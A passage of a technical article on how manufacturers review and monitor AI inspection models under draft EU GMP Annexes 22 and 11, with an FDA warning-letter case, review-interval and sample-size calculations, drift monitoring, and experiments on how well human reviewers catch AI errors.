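An inspector cannot review every output on a fast line. At 100,000 tablets an hour, about 28 pass the camera every second. Checking only the marked tablets would not be enough, because "no mark" is also an output. The factory can slow the line to a human pace, which removes much of the reason for buying the model, or it can do the testing it skipped. Reduced testing therefore suits decisions that are few and slow. A quality team that classifies 20 production incidents a month can realistically examine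 each of the model's suggestions.

Even when human review allows a manufacturer to test its model less, the manufacturer has to show that its reviewers are consistent. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this the harder part, because most teams have much more practice in testing software. Showing that an inspector reliably finds foreign tablets requires a supply of foreign tablets, which the factory lacked when it cut back on testing the model.

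Drapeau proposes treating a reviewer's competence as specific to one system, one version and one use. When the supplier updates the model, the factory would have to reassess the reviewer as well. He also wants to test whether reviewers can catch particular errors, such as an altered fact in a document they review under time pressure. A course on AI risks would not count towards competence. The proposal fits clause 3.3 well, but Drapeau bases it on experience with other GMP qualifications and reports no trial of it.

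### Models that the draft keeps out of critical uses

Draft Annex 22 covers only models that are both static and deterministic. A static model does not change while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use any other kind of model in critical applications, nor should they use generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Manufacturers may use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff are always responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit the purpose.

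PIC/S does not explain the exclusion in the draft, but part of the reasoning is easy to infer. A test result is evidence about the version of the model that was tested, and a model since updated with data from 50 more batches is a different version. Drapeau adds several difficulties with language models. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated output, and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. The probability a model assigns to a word does not measure whether the statement is true. And a supplier that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer's knowledge.

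ISPE argued that companies should be allowed to use all these models in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the use by its risk. It objected to the split between critical and non-critical uses because risk comes in degrees and the draft does not define a "direct impact", so cautious companies might treat too many uses as critical. ISPE also pointed to measures that suit variable outputs, such as calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. Drapeau notes that people are variable too, and that GMP has always dealt with this by training and qualifying them and monitoring their work.

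Industry has the stronger argument about variable outputs. A model that gives slightly different answers each time but finds 99.9% of foreign tablets over many runs is safer than one that misses the same tablet every time. Determinism makes a test repeatable but does not make the model accurate. The argument is weaker for models that learn during use or that a supplier can change unannounced, because the model on the production line may no longer be the one the manufacturer tested. Requiring control over model versions would address that problem more directly than banning probabilistic outputs.

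The regulators are reconsidering the draft. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on it in notes of a February meeting. Paris (2026) writes in *European GMP Regulations* that one of their main themes was opposition to a categorical ban on particular technologies. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide whether to shift the focus from the type of model to its impact and how manufacturers can reduce the risks.

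To help with that decision, EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented their views in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). The questions focused on guardrails, which are technical measures meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked what human oversight is still necessary when guardrails are in place, and whether no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from three industry and professional associations, so the open day probably leaned towards the case for relaxing the exclusion.

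In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of that year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, gives early 2027 for publication. The annex was still a draft when Bhandari's column appeared on 4 November, so manufacturers have only the July 2025 wording to plan with, and both the exclusion and the clauses on human review may change.

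### When nobody reviewed what the AI wrote

In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drug products and used generative AI in work that plainly affected their quality. The company told the inspectors it used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, the documents that set out how to make and check each product.

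In its warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA faulted the company for not reviewing these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), under which a drug maker's quality control unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

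That reply points to a weakness of output review. A reviewer who checks only what is on the page will approve a procedure if each sentence is correct, even when an entire legal requirement is missing. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to know beforehand what a complete set of procedures contains.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, the FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. A drug company's quality unit has the authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished products, and it reviews production records before a batch leaves the building. A reviewer in this unit therefore has the authority to hold back a doubtful batch, which a quality engineer in another industry may lack.

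The letter addresses one company and concerns documents, not predictions, so taking "any output" literally and having a person clear each verdict of a tablet camera would go too far. The difference affects how much review is needed. A plant has a limited number of specifications, and a mistake in one can affect every batch made under it, so it makes sense for a person to approve each one before use. A camera produces millions of verdicts, each about a single tablet, and a manufacturer can test its accuracy beforehand, which is hardly possible for a newly written procedure.

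The case is also poor evidence of how much harm unreviewed AI does, because the plant might have broken most of the same rules without any AI. The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, had not tested its ingredients adequately, and sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. Its quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter.

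### Periodic review of the whole system

The EU is also revising Annex 11 of its GMP guidelines, which covers all computerised systems used to make medicines. Annex 22 supplements it, so both would apply to the tablet model. Under clause 14 of the draft revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, manufacturers should conduct periodic reviews after a system goes into operation. Each review should establish whether the system is still fit for its intended use and in a validated state, or whether the manufacturer must change or revalidate it.

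The draft's list of what to review, where applicable, includes changes to hardware, software, configuration and documents since the last review, whether or not anyone approved them. Reviewers should also assess the combined effect of several changes. This complements change control, which usually deals with changes one at a time. For example, a factory may have decided, with good reasons in each case, that a new lamp, a software patch and a slightly different coating did not require a new test. Reviewers have to consider the three decisions together before it becomes obvious that the model now works under conditions nobody has tested.

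The other part follows up on incidents, earlier findings, maintenance and calibration, suppliers' performance, backups and changes in the law. The list is not meant to be complete and does not mention the accuracy of a model's outputs, so a sensible manufacturer would add the results of the monitoring under Annex 22. Without them, reviewers could find every document in order even though the camera was missing foreign tablets.

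Pharmaceutical Online gives an example of a problem found by reviewing accumulated outputs. Bhandari advised a drug company that used an AI tool to classify production incidents by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. During a periodic review, he and the client compared the results by site and noticed that one site's incidents were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave low scores when it did not detect familiar terms such as "sterile", so it rated some high-risk incidents too low. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at any site whose data was not used to train it.

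This is a consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures, so it cannot show how common such errors are. It is still evidence against the view, which clause 10.5 might suggest, that approving every output is the strongest form of review. The company already had a person approving each output, and the error continued for months. A lightly tested model needs periodic review of its record as well as approval of each output.

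Draft Annex 11 is more specific about when to do a narrower check, the review of audit trails. An audit trail is an automatic log of what users entered, changed or deleted. Under the draft, people not directly involved in the work should review this log before the company releases the batch, unless the company can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later. The deadline depends on when an error becomes hard to undo, and the same timing would suit checks on a sample of AI outputs. For example, a factory that inspects 200 tablets accepted by the AI from each batch before release can still stop the batch.

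The periodic review itself has no such deadline. The manufacturer should set the frequency and justify it by the risk to product quality, patient safety and data integrity. This clause is also still a draft. According to Paris, the drafters had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to work through in April. If the clause is adopted unchanged, a factory that reviews its tablet model once a year will have to explain to an inspector why yearly review is frequent enough.

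## Calculating how often to review and how many outputs

A plant that has to justify its review interval can start from a calculation that engineers already use for safety devices, many of which stand idle for years. A shutdown valve, for example, stays open until it has to close, and if it seizes before then, the running process looks the same. Engineers therefore schedule proof tests to find hidden faults, and work out the interval from how often such faults arise and how long each one would last.

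### The proof-test formula

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year and the plant tests the device every T years. A fault can start at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next test finds it. If faults are rare, the device is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With λ = 0.1, or one fault in ten years on average, a device tested annually is out of action about 5% of the time.

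That result assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, spell out what this means. The conditions of the test match those of a real emergency, the test reveals every hidden fault and causes none, and the repair leaves the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. Where they are not, engineers assume that the test can find only a share c of the faults, known as the coverage. The remaining faults last until someone overhauls or replaces the device at the end of its service life, L. The formula becomes:

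unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

If λ = 0.1 a year, c = 0.8 and L = 10 years, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.10 with annual tests, so the device is unavailable 14% of the time. Quarterly tests reduce the first term to 0.01 and the total to 11%. Four times as much testing removes only about a fifth of the unavailability, because most of it comes from faults that the test can't find at any frequency. Raising the coverage to 0.95 would help more, bringing the total down to about 7% with annual tests. Engineers often overlook coverage, as Merten notes in *Safety* (2025), and their safety claims are then too optimistic.

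Coverage can also mean the chance that a single test finds a fault that is present. Rausand and Lundteigen mention that some engineers use the term this way, but they set the difference aside. For human review the difference is large. If a tester overlooks one fault in five through inattention, the next test has another 80% chance of finding it. Going from annual to quarterly tests then cuts the unavailability from about 7.5% to 1.9%. Frequent checks help with lapses in attention, but not with errors that the check cannot show. For example, a reviewer who looks at the same photograph as the model will never see a void inside a solder joint, however many photographs the plant provides.

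A plant can estimate the coverage of its reviews with the method Rausand and Lundteigen recommend for valves. For each type of failure, they judge how well the test can reveal it and how far to trust the result, then weight the answers by how common each type is. If 70% of the defects a model misses are surface cracks, of which reviewers catch 90%, and the other 30% are internal voids, of which they catch none, the coverage is 63%. Hiring more reviewers would not raise the catch rate for voids, but X-raying a few parts would.

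### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

For an inspection model, it makes sense to calculate how many bad parts get through before anyone notices the failure, rather than the share of time the device is unavailable. A seized valve does no harm until an emergency, but a failing inspection model does harm each time it accepts a bad part that then goes to a customer.

Assuming a constant failure rate is a bigger difficulty. Engineers can estimate λ for a valve from the records of many similar valves, but no such records exist for a particular model on a particular line. There is also little reason to expect the model's failures to be evenly spaced, because they cluster around changes such as a new supplier, a replaced lamp or a software update. A model with "one failure every two years" might go four years without one and then fail twice in the month after a change of alloy. Retraining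 a model to fix one kind of error can also introduce another, so it can't be assumed to make the model as good as new, unlike repairing a valve.

Errors in AI systems are also correlated. Two cameras that run the same model will tend to misjudge the same part for the same reason, so the second camera adds little protection. Two valves in a row protect better because they mostly fail separately, although engineers still add a term for causes that disable both. The correlation does help reviewers in one way, because a fault found on one line is probably present on the others. NEI's *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007), a guide from the US nuclear industry's trade association, gives formulas for two redundant components. Both are out of action for λ²T²/3 of the time if staff test them one straight after the other, but only 5λ²T²/24 if the tests alternate at even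 spacing. Staggering should help even more with shared faults. If two lines run the same model and each has a monthly review, holding the reviews two weeks apart means that somebody checks the model every fortnight, without adding any reviews.

The structure of the problem does carry over. A fault starts at an unknown moment and lasts until the next check, or longer if the reviewers miss it.

### How many outputs to review

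Let p be the error rate, here the share of accepted parts that are actually bad. Let q be the reviewer's detection rate for those bad parts. One randomly chosen part then reveals the problem with probability pq, and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − pq. All n parts in a sample fail to reveal it with probability (1 − pq)^n, so the chance that the review finds at least one error is:

d = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

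The delay follows from d and the review interval T. On average, the first review comes T/2 after the fault begins. If each review has the same chance d of finding the fault, the plant needs 1/d reviews on average, and each one after the first adds another T. The mean delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or:

mean delay = T(1/d − 1/2)

With a perfect review, d = 1 and the delay is T/2, as for the proof test.

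Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, and a change in the lighting causes the model to wrongly pass 1% of them, or 100 bad parts a day. Each review samples that day's output, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the sample. The table compares five plans.

| Review plan | Chance that one review finds the fault | Mean delay | Bad parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 parts every 30 days | 95% | 16.6 days | about 1,660 |
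| 373 parts every 7 days | 95% | 3.9 days | about 390 |
| 100 parts every 30 days | 55% | 39.3 days | about 3,900 |
| 87 parts every 7 days | 50% | 10.4 days | about 1,040 |
| 12 parts every day | 9% | 10.4 days | about 1,040 |

The third plan shows the danger of reviewing small samples at long intervals. Reviewers look at about a quarter as many parts as in the first plan, but the fault lasts more than a month on average because nearly half of the reviews done while the model is failing give a clean result.

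The last two plans take about the same amount of work as the first. Spreading 373 parts over the month in weekly samples cuts the losses by more than a third, even though each weekly review has at best an even chance of catching the problem. Reviewing a dozen parts a day instead doesn't reduce the losses further. Once the reviews are this small, the delay depends almost entirely on how many parts people examine per day, so the plant can shorten it only by paying for more reviewing. Daily samples may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as covering every shift, but weekly ones will usually be easier to organise and to do carefully.

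### What the example assumes

The detection rate of 80% is an assumption, and experiments with human reviewers show that it can be much lower. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, the monthly review of 373 parts finds the fault 78% of the time, and about 2,370 bad parts get through instead of 1,660. That planning error is tolerable. It would be far more serious if the reviewers' mistakes were not independent, because the formula assumes a separate 80% chance of catching each bad part. If the new lighting hides the crack from people as well as from the model, q is close to zero for every bad part, and no sample is large enough to find the fault reliably.

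The formula also assumes a random sample of accepted parts. If the plant draws the sample only from the output of the 30th, it will miss a fault that began on the 5th and disappeared on the 12th, perhaps because a cloudy week ended. Sampling from the whole month's output would give the plant a chance of catching that fault, but the review would take longer to find a lasting fault because some of the sampled parts would date from before it began. In the example, the mean delay rises from 16.6 days to about 25. Weekly samples from the whole week's output are a fair compromise.

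The formula also assumes that a single error is enough to expose the problem, which is true only if the model is normally almost perfect. Suppose the model always lets through 0.1% bad parts and the plant accepts this. Reviewers will then catch an error in about a quarter of 373-part samples even when nothing has changed, and people who investigate a false alarm every fourth month may stop taking the alarms seriously. If the plant acts only on two or more errors, false alarms fall to about 4% of reviews, but the chance of finding the lighting fault also falls, from 95% to 80%, and the mean delay rises to 22.5 days. A larger sample can make up for these losses.

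All of these delays are averages. If the lamp changes the day after a monthly review, about 2,900 bad parts will have passed before the next one, and that review has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the fault. A plant that cannot tolerate delays this long should plan for them rather than for the average.

### How severity should change the answer

The number of bad parts doesn't measure the harm they do. If one in 100,000 of them injures somebody, the expected number of injuries from 1,660 bad parts is 0.02, and a monthly review may be defensible. If one in 1,000 does, each such fault can be expected to injure one or two people. A plant can therefore first decide how many bad parts of each kind it could accept, then pick the smallest error rate it needs to find, and finally solve for the review interval. If the limit in the example is 200 bad parts, the mean delay can't exceed two days,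 and the plant has to review 373 parts about every three days.

It also matters whether the plant can get the parts back. A company that keeps finished parts in its warehouse for a week and reviews them weekly has a 95% chance of finding the lighting fault before any bad part leaves the site. For many plants, delaying shipment by a few days is probably cheaper than quadrupling the number of reviews.

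Sampling does not work for the most severe defects, because even an error rate too low for a sample of practical size to detect is unacceptable. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error when the error rate is 0.01%, or one bad part a day, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would have to examine about 37,400 parts, nearly four days' production. For these defects, a plant has to have a person approve every output, add a second kind of sensor, or test the model directly.

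Testing the model directly can take very few parts. Suppose that 2% of the parts in the example are defective, that the model normally rejects practically all of these, and that the new lighting makes it miss half of them. An operator who sends a tray of ten known bad parts past the camera at the start of a shift has a 99.9% chance of seeing the model accept at least one. This is a true proof test, with the limits that Rausand and Lundteigen describe. It covers only the types of defect in the tray, and only if the tray passes the camera under the same conditions as ordinary production. The plant still needs the random sample, because the test cannot reveal a new kind of crack that nobody has thought to include.

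### Changing the effort with the results

A plant can't use any of these calculations to decide what to do after ten good reviews or two bad ones. Factories that inspect deliveries by sampling have had formal rules for this for decades. The main international standard is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition appeared in January 2026. Vandenbemden, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces it to an American military standard, MIL-STD-105. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot, counts the bad items and accepts or refuses the lot. The sampling plan depends on the acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average quality the buyer will tolerate over a long series of lots.

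The standard's switching rules make inspection stricter when quality falls and can make it lighter when quality stays good. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the stricter inspection protects the buyer automatically, while the lighter one is an incentive that the responsible authority may or may not grant. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the numbers in a chart that has no skip-lot step and so probably follows the 1999 edition:

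| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inspectors refuse two out of five or fewer consecutive lots | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Inspectors accept five consecutive lots | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Inspectors refuse five lots | Stop sampling inspection |
| Normal | A running score of good results reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | Inspectors refuse one lot | Normal inspection |

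The 2026 edition adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which some lots from a supplier with a very good record are accepted without inspection. ISO (2005), an earlier standard, describes the principle of choosing the uninspected lots at random, with a fixed probability. This prevents anyone from saving doubtful lots for days without inspection.

A plant could treat a week's verdicts from a model as a lot. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a summary by the American national standards body ANSI, lists data and records among the things the schemes cover, and Vandenbemden notes that "supplier" now includes a department that releases products to the next process in the same company. Two failed weekly samples out of five would then move the plant to larger samples, and five good ones in a row would move it back. The switch back is harder to trigger, which is appropriate for a safety-relevant output. The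 schemes' stopping rule could serve as the plant's threshold for returning to manual inspection.

The ISO standard needs two adaptations for reviewing AI outputs. ISO intends it for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process, and requires separate treatment of different processes. An updated model is arguably a different process, so a plant should not carry the old version's good record over to the new one. The switching rules also depend on inspectors catching the errors in their samples. If the model wrongly passes 1% of parts and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors they see, weekly samples of 373 still give them a 15% chance of reporting no errors for five weeks in a row, and the plant would then reduce its reviews. For reviewers who catch 80%, the chance is less than one in a million. The 2026 edition has a clause on inspection errors, and a plant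 that wants to relax its reviews because of a clean record should first test how well its reviewers catch errors.

### How US nuclear plants lengthen a test interval

Sampling rules allow less inspection when past results have been good. American nuclear plants must also calculate what could go wrong if they wait longer between tests. Their licences used to fix the frequency of each safety test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described a change in the Federal Register (2009) that moves most time-based frequencies into a programme each plant controls. The programme excludes tests that follow an event or depend on the equipment's condition.

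Under NEI's procedure, the plant normally lengthens the interval by one step, for example from monthly to quarterly. Engineers then calculate how much more often the reactor core would suffer damage if faults in the tested equipment went unnoticed for longer. The increase must stay below one in a million per year for a single change and below one in 100,000 per year for all changes together. The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. Because their estimate of the failure rate may be wrong, the engineers repeat the calculation with a rate three times as high. If the result exceeds the limits, the plant needs good additional reasons to go ahead.

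A panel of experienced staff makes the decision, considering factors the calculation leaves out, such as the test history, the manufacturer's advice, and whether the test helps maintain the equipment by moving its bearings or cleaning its contacts. After the change, the plant watches for rising failure rates. It may not lengthen the same interval again until the equipment has passed three tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. US rail rules likewise tie inspection intervals to defect thresholds.

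Three passes in a row are weak evidence on their own, because a device that failed 60% of its tests would still pass three in a row about once in sixteen attempts. The nuclear procedure can rely on so few because most of the evidence comes from failure records for similar components and a detailed model of the whole plant. Users of an AI inspection system generally have neither, so they would need many more good reviews before lengthening an interval. The sample-size formula gives some idea of how many.

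The practice of tripling the failure rate is easy to apply to reviews of AI outputs. In the worked example, where a fault affects 1% of parts, a plant that moves from weekly to monthly reviews should expect about 1,660 bad parts per fault instead of 390. If the fault affects 3% of parts, the first monthly review is almost certain to find it, but by then about 4,500 bad parts have passed on average. The plant should move to monthly reviews only if its manager would accept that number.

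This kind of flexibility takes work. Li and Billings (2018), in *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights*, report that the Callaway plant in Missouri received approval for its programme in July 2011 but had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017, one of them for a weekly battery inspection. They attribute much of the difficulty, at Callaway and elsewhere, to unclear ownership and the need for several departments to supply data. They found it helpful to put a manager in charge and to separate running the programme from calculating risk. Callaway may have been unusually slow. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* counts 270 changes to test programmes that would have needed an additional review if the NRC had not accepted the industry's position in a dispute. NEI says this review would have brought little safety benefit, but it represents the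 plants and so has an interest in that conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same when people test less often. A valve that nobody moves may seize more often, so a longer interval could both increase failures and leave them undetected for longer. *A Bayesian Method for Estimating Potential Impact of Increase in STI* (Cofre-Martel, Rochon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this effect on the failure rate from plant data. With AI outputs, less frequent review may leave the reviewers out of practice, although it does not degrade the model itself.

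### Reviews that start with an alarm

A triggered review can find a fault much sooner than any scheduled one. If the plant in the example reviews 373 accepted parts straight after any work on the lighting, it has a 95% chance of finding the fault that same day. For events that people know about, triggered reviews need only a list of those events and someone responsible for acting on it. The nuclear programme excludes event-driven tests, which suggests a good rule for AI reviews. A long clean record may justify less frequent scheduled reviews, but not skipping the review after an update.

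The plant has to rely on automatic monitoring for events that nobody notices. The oldest tool is the control chart, a graph of some daily figure with limits calculated from its normal variation. If the model in the example normally rejects 2% of 10,000 parts, the daily number of rejects will vary by chance around 200, with a standard deviation of 14. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side, here 158 and 242. A figure outside them is a sign of something other than chance, though a stable process will produce one by chance about once a year. To find smaller lasting shifts, the plant can use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up the daily deviations so that many small ones in the same direction eventually push the total past a limit.

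With the new lighting, the model misses half of the defective parts and rejects 100 a day instead of 200. The control chart shows this on the first day, more than two weeks earlier than the monthly review would on average. But this is a favourable case. If the true share of defects normally varies between 1% and 3% with the quality of the raw material, the control limits have to be wider, and a drop to 100 falls within them. The new lighting may also produce reflections that cause the model to reject 100 sound parts a day. Total rejections are then back at 200 and the chart shows no change, although the model is making 200 errors a day.

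Input-drift measures compare the images themselves with a reference set, such as images from when the plant tested the model. A program reduces each image to a few numbers, perhaps brightness, contrast and sharpness, and measures how far their distribution has shifted. In the example, it would very likely detect the problem with the lamp, including in the case with the reflections. It is harder to decide how large a shift matters. With 10,000 images in each set, a common statistical test will report a "significant" difference when the two distributions differ by as little as two percentage points at their widest gap, and most such differences have no effect on the verdicts. A plant that charts 50 such numbers with the usual limits can expect a false alarm about once a week. If the program compares each week with the week before, instead of with a fixed reference set, a lamp that dims slowly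 over a year may never set off an alarm.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines feature drift as a change in the inputs, concept drift as a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer, and prediction drift as a change in the outputs. A plant can measure prediction drift without knowing any right answers, but according to the paper, this drift does not establish that the model has become less accurate. Concept drift is the most troublesome for a factory. If an engineer tightens the tolerance for a solder joint, no chart of inputs or outputs can show that the model's verdicts are now out of date, so somebody has to inspect joints and compare them with the model's outputs.

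There is little evidence that such monitoring works in practice. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on machine-learning systems in real use, 39 of which were websites for monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. Only two sources monitored concept drift, and only one dealt with models that run on a local device, as those in inspection cameras often do. The tools mostly automate detection and notification, while people still do much of the work of setting thresholds, finding causes and fixing problems.

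Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reach a similar view from 44 studies, few of which tested their mechanisms in realistic or long-running production. They also warn that a model's accuracy can fall while processor load, memory use and other measures of system health remain normal. Both reviews cover software of all kinds, and neither reports what share of real faults an alarm catches in a factory. A plant that wants this figure has to collect it by recording, for every fault found in a scheduled review, whether an alarm had gone off first.

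The figure matters because having alarms makes it tempting to review less. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the same choice for valves. Operators can move a shutdown valve part of the way without stopping production, which reveals some faults but not all. Some plants add this partial test and run the full test as often as before, which makes them safer. Others use it to postpone the full test, which saves money and leaves them as safe as before if they have estimated the partial test's coverage correctly.

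Suppose the plant in the example installs an alarm and then goes from monthly to quarterly reviews of 373 parts. A fault that sets off the alarm lets through almost no bad parts, but one that the alarm misses lasts about 50 days and lets through nearly 5,000. If the alarm catches half of all faults, the average is about 2,500 bad parts per fault, compared with 1,660 with monthly reviews and no alarm. The change reduces the number of bad parts only if the alarm catches more than two thirds of the faults. Until the plant has records to show this, it should keep the monthly review alongside the alarm.

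## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

The parts line example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the bad parts they examine. In experiments, people have caught between 39% and 97% of an AI system's errors. The share they catch depends a lot on what the screen shows them and how rare the errors are.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The most useful industrial evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well Siemens workers at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspect circuit boards with an AI model's help. The test took place in the summer of 2021, so the model is old, though the workers' task has probably changed less. Fifty-six people took part, which was everyone available on one shift. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board.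 The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years of work experience.

Each worker judged the same 200 photographs, for a total of 9,600 assessments. In 28 of the photographs the board was defective, for instance missing a component. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per photograph, and could compare each board with a picture of a good one. The model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the model detected a possible fault.

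Balanced accuracy, in the first row of the table, is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejects and the share of good boards that the worker approves.

| | AI alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
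| Correct AI predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model would have done without them. They overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, but it made few of these. At its error rates, the model would make about five errors in 200 boards, passing two defective boards and rejecting three good ones. A typical worker with the score alone corrected about four of these errors but also overruled 6.5% of the 195 or so correct predictions, which created nearly 13 new errors. Review therefore raised the total number of errors from five to about 13, and the number of defective boards passed from two to about five. With heatmaps, the total number of errors fell to about three.

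The same arithmetic applies whenever the reviewer's verdict replaces the model's. If the model is wrong on 2.5% of boards and the reviewer catches 86.4% of those errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than 2.2% of the correct predictions. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, that limit drops to less than one in a thousand, which few people could manage at five seconds per board. A plant shouldn't weigh all errors equally, since it may reasonably accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous defect. But the arithmetic is another reason why a reviewer's disagreement should not be the final verdict.

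The 96.9% is not the detection rate that a plant needs for its calculations. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the figure rests on about five defective boards, and the model had missed only about two of those. Reviewers who periodically check accepted parts are looking for the defects that the model missed. The workers with heatmaps found almost the same share of defective boards as the model alone, 93.0% against 92.9%. They did better than the model almost entirely because they cleared good boards that it had rejected.

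The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the workers would have done better by judging each board before seeing the score, as an independent reviewer preferably should. It does show fairly convincingly that the display matters. Heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and the workers took about five seconds per board with or without them. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

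### The same test with radiologists

In the second half of the paper, a medical experiment from early 2024, heatmaps had the less welcome effect of making radiologists agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Radiologists who saw only the model's score overruled 57.7% of its wrong predictions and followed 72.4% of its correct ones. Those who also saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions and followed 82.1% of the correct ones.

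Senoner and colleagues count this experiment as a success for heatmaps because balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. That is fair if the aim is to make good decisions overall. If the reviewer's job is to find the model's mistakes, overruling a smaller share of them is a worse result, though this drop is again based on about five images. Both groups of radiologists still found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, whereas the model alone found 71.4%. But they also raised false alarms on roughly a quarter to a third of the healthy X-rays, compared with 7% for the model.

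The results probably differ partly because a factory worker can check a heatmap at a glance. If the heatmap marks a spot where a capacitor should be, the worker can use the reference picture to tell whether it is missing. A radiologist who follows a heatmap to a faint shadow still has to decide what the shadow is, and the heatmap itself suggests an answer. Factories have both kinds of inspection. A missing screw is easy to confirm, but a hairline crack in a rough casting takes more judgment. Senoner and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants saw some deliberately biased explanations, which may have made them trust the real ones less.

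People accepted between 3% and 14% of the model's wrong predictions in the factory, and between 42% and 49% in the X-ray test. These figures are rough upper limits on the effect of automation bias, because some people would have made the same mistakes unaided. In the factory, the group given only the score trusted the model too little.

### Why people miss rare errors

In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or a lesion, which Senoner and colleagues acknowledge is a higher share than their participants would see at work. Rarity alone makes people much more likely to miss what they are looking for. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota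 (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and abnormalities in medical images, and among medical professionals at work.

Two things seem to change when targets become rare. People stop searching sooner, and they demand more evidence before they report a target. Neither means that they have become worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates that ability, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence a person demands, called the criterion. If z converts a percentage to its position on the normal curve, the two measures are:

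sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

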